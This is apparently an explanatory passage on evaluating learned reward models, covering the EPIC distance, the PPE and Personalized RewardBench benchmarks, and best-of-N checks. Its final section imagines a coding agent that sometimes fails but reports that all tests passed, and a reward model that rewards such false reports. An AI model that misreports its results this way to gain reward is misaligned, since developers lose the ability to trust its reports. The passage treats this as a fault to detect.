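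### Measuring the distance to the true reward

If the true reward is known, a developer can compare the learned reward with it directly. Rewards that look very different can lead to the same best behaviour, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes the harmless differences before comparing the rewards.

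The first step puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The average is over states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$, drawn independently from fixed distributions. The averaged terms exactly cancel any potential shaping.

The second step takes a sample of transitions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

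$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for complete opposition. Correlation ignores the scale of the rewards, so multiplying one of them by a positive number changes nothing.

Take a robot that earns 1 for every step that ends at its charger. A learned reward has doubled this and added shaping, with $\Phi=10$ at the charger, $\Phi=0$ elsewhere and $\gamma=0.9$. If all four moves are equally likely, the two steps give:

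| Move | True reward | Learned reward | True, standardised | Learned, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere to elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Elsewhere to charger | 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Charger to elsewhere | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.74, which would give a distance of 0.36. Standardising them raises the correlation to 1 and reduces the distance to 0. A distance of 0 is correct here because both rewards have the same best policies in every environment. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward a developer can lose by optimising the learned one, even if the effects of actions change.

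The limit is useful only if the sampled transitions cover the behaviour the policy ends up producing. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, a distance measured on the training data alone would have favoured the larger network, which was worse on the states the trained policies visited.

Drawing states independently also produces many transitions that could never happen, and a learned reward may be arbitrary on them. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) proposed a version that uses a model of the environment to avoid such transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that also ignore redistribution between the possible results of an action. These distances suit a reward that will be used in only one environment, but a reward that will be moved to another needs a distance that counts redistribution, as EPIC does.

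All these measures need the true reward as one of their two inputs. Researchers have it in a simulator or in experiments with a gold model. Without it, they can only measure how much two learned rewards differ, and two models that miss the same thing will look similar.

### Checking tests against results in use

Another approach is to ask which test scores predict good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check.

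The researchers let a reward model pick from one answer, then two, and so on up to all 32, and plotted the share of correct picks. On programming problems, many of the curves rose and then fell, a decline that a test on pairs can miss. The curves fell because larger sets were more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrated.

Frick and colleagues tested which scores mattered by training nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and direct preference optimisation then trained the copy to prefer those choices. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error.

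Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average. That makes sense if a policy can exploit whichever subject its reward model judges badly. But with nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best of many measures.

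PPE can therefore show whether a reward model is weak in a particular subject or fails when choosing among many answers. Its check against real use could not show how a reward model scores behaviour that a policy discovers during reinforcement learning, because all the training answers came from the original model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 pairs of answers to test whether a reward model can tell what suits a particular person. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's stated needs and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters found both kinds of answer accurate and helpful overall, but on the personal criteria they gave the first kind an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The study also included reinforcement learning.

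The best reward model reached 75.9 percent in its strongest subject area. In the main test, the models did not see the user's history, so they could succeed only where personal needs matched what most people want. When the researchers gave one model the user's actual criteria, it scored 98 to 99 percent. Most of the failures reflect missing information about the user.

Six of the reward models were then used to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy. The table compares the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on these two tasks. Spearman's correlation treats all positions alike, while NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives the most weight to the top positions.

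| Measure | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.927 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts performance in use. It did better than two earlier personal benchmarks, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. With only six models, Spearman's correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The NDCG figures are high partly because a random order of six models would average about 0.70, and most of the benchmark's improvement over that came from putting the right model first. The model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark came second in both uses.

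The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and two of the six reward models left the policy worse than it started. Their accuracy did not predict this, since both were more accurate than the model that came second.

### An imagined reward model

Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, fails but reports that all tests passed in 10 percent, and fails and reports the failure in the other 70 percent. A reward model has learned to give 1 to any attempt that reports success and 0 to the rest, with ties broken at random.

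The reward model correctly ranks 94 percent of pairs of one solved and one failed attempt, because only one failed attempt in eight includes a false report of success and the model guesses right on half of those. With three failed attempts beside each solved one, accuracy drops to 83 percent, which many developers would still accept. Paraphrasing the reports does not change its accuracy, because the model recognises a claim of success in any wording.

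Best-of-N selection uncovers the problem, but only when N is large. The table shows how often the chosen attempt has really solved the task.

| Attempts to choose from | This reward model | A perfect one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 36% |
| 4 | 51% | 59% |
| 16 | 66% | 97% |

Among 16 attempts, at least one nearly always reports success, but a third of such reports are false and the reward model cannot distinguish them from the true ones. A developer who reruns the tests knows the true reward, and so could also detect this fault by measuring the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. Treating each attempt as a single action gives a distance of 0.34.

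Reinforcement learning would make this worse, because a false report is the only behaviour that scores 1 on tasks the agent cannot solve. Training would therefore replace honest admissions of failure with false reports. Tien and colleagues check whether a reward model scores a bad policy trained on it above a good one, which would catch the problem only after training. Before training the agent, the developer could count how many false reports the reward model accepts, then give it the test log and comparisons in which the false report loses.
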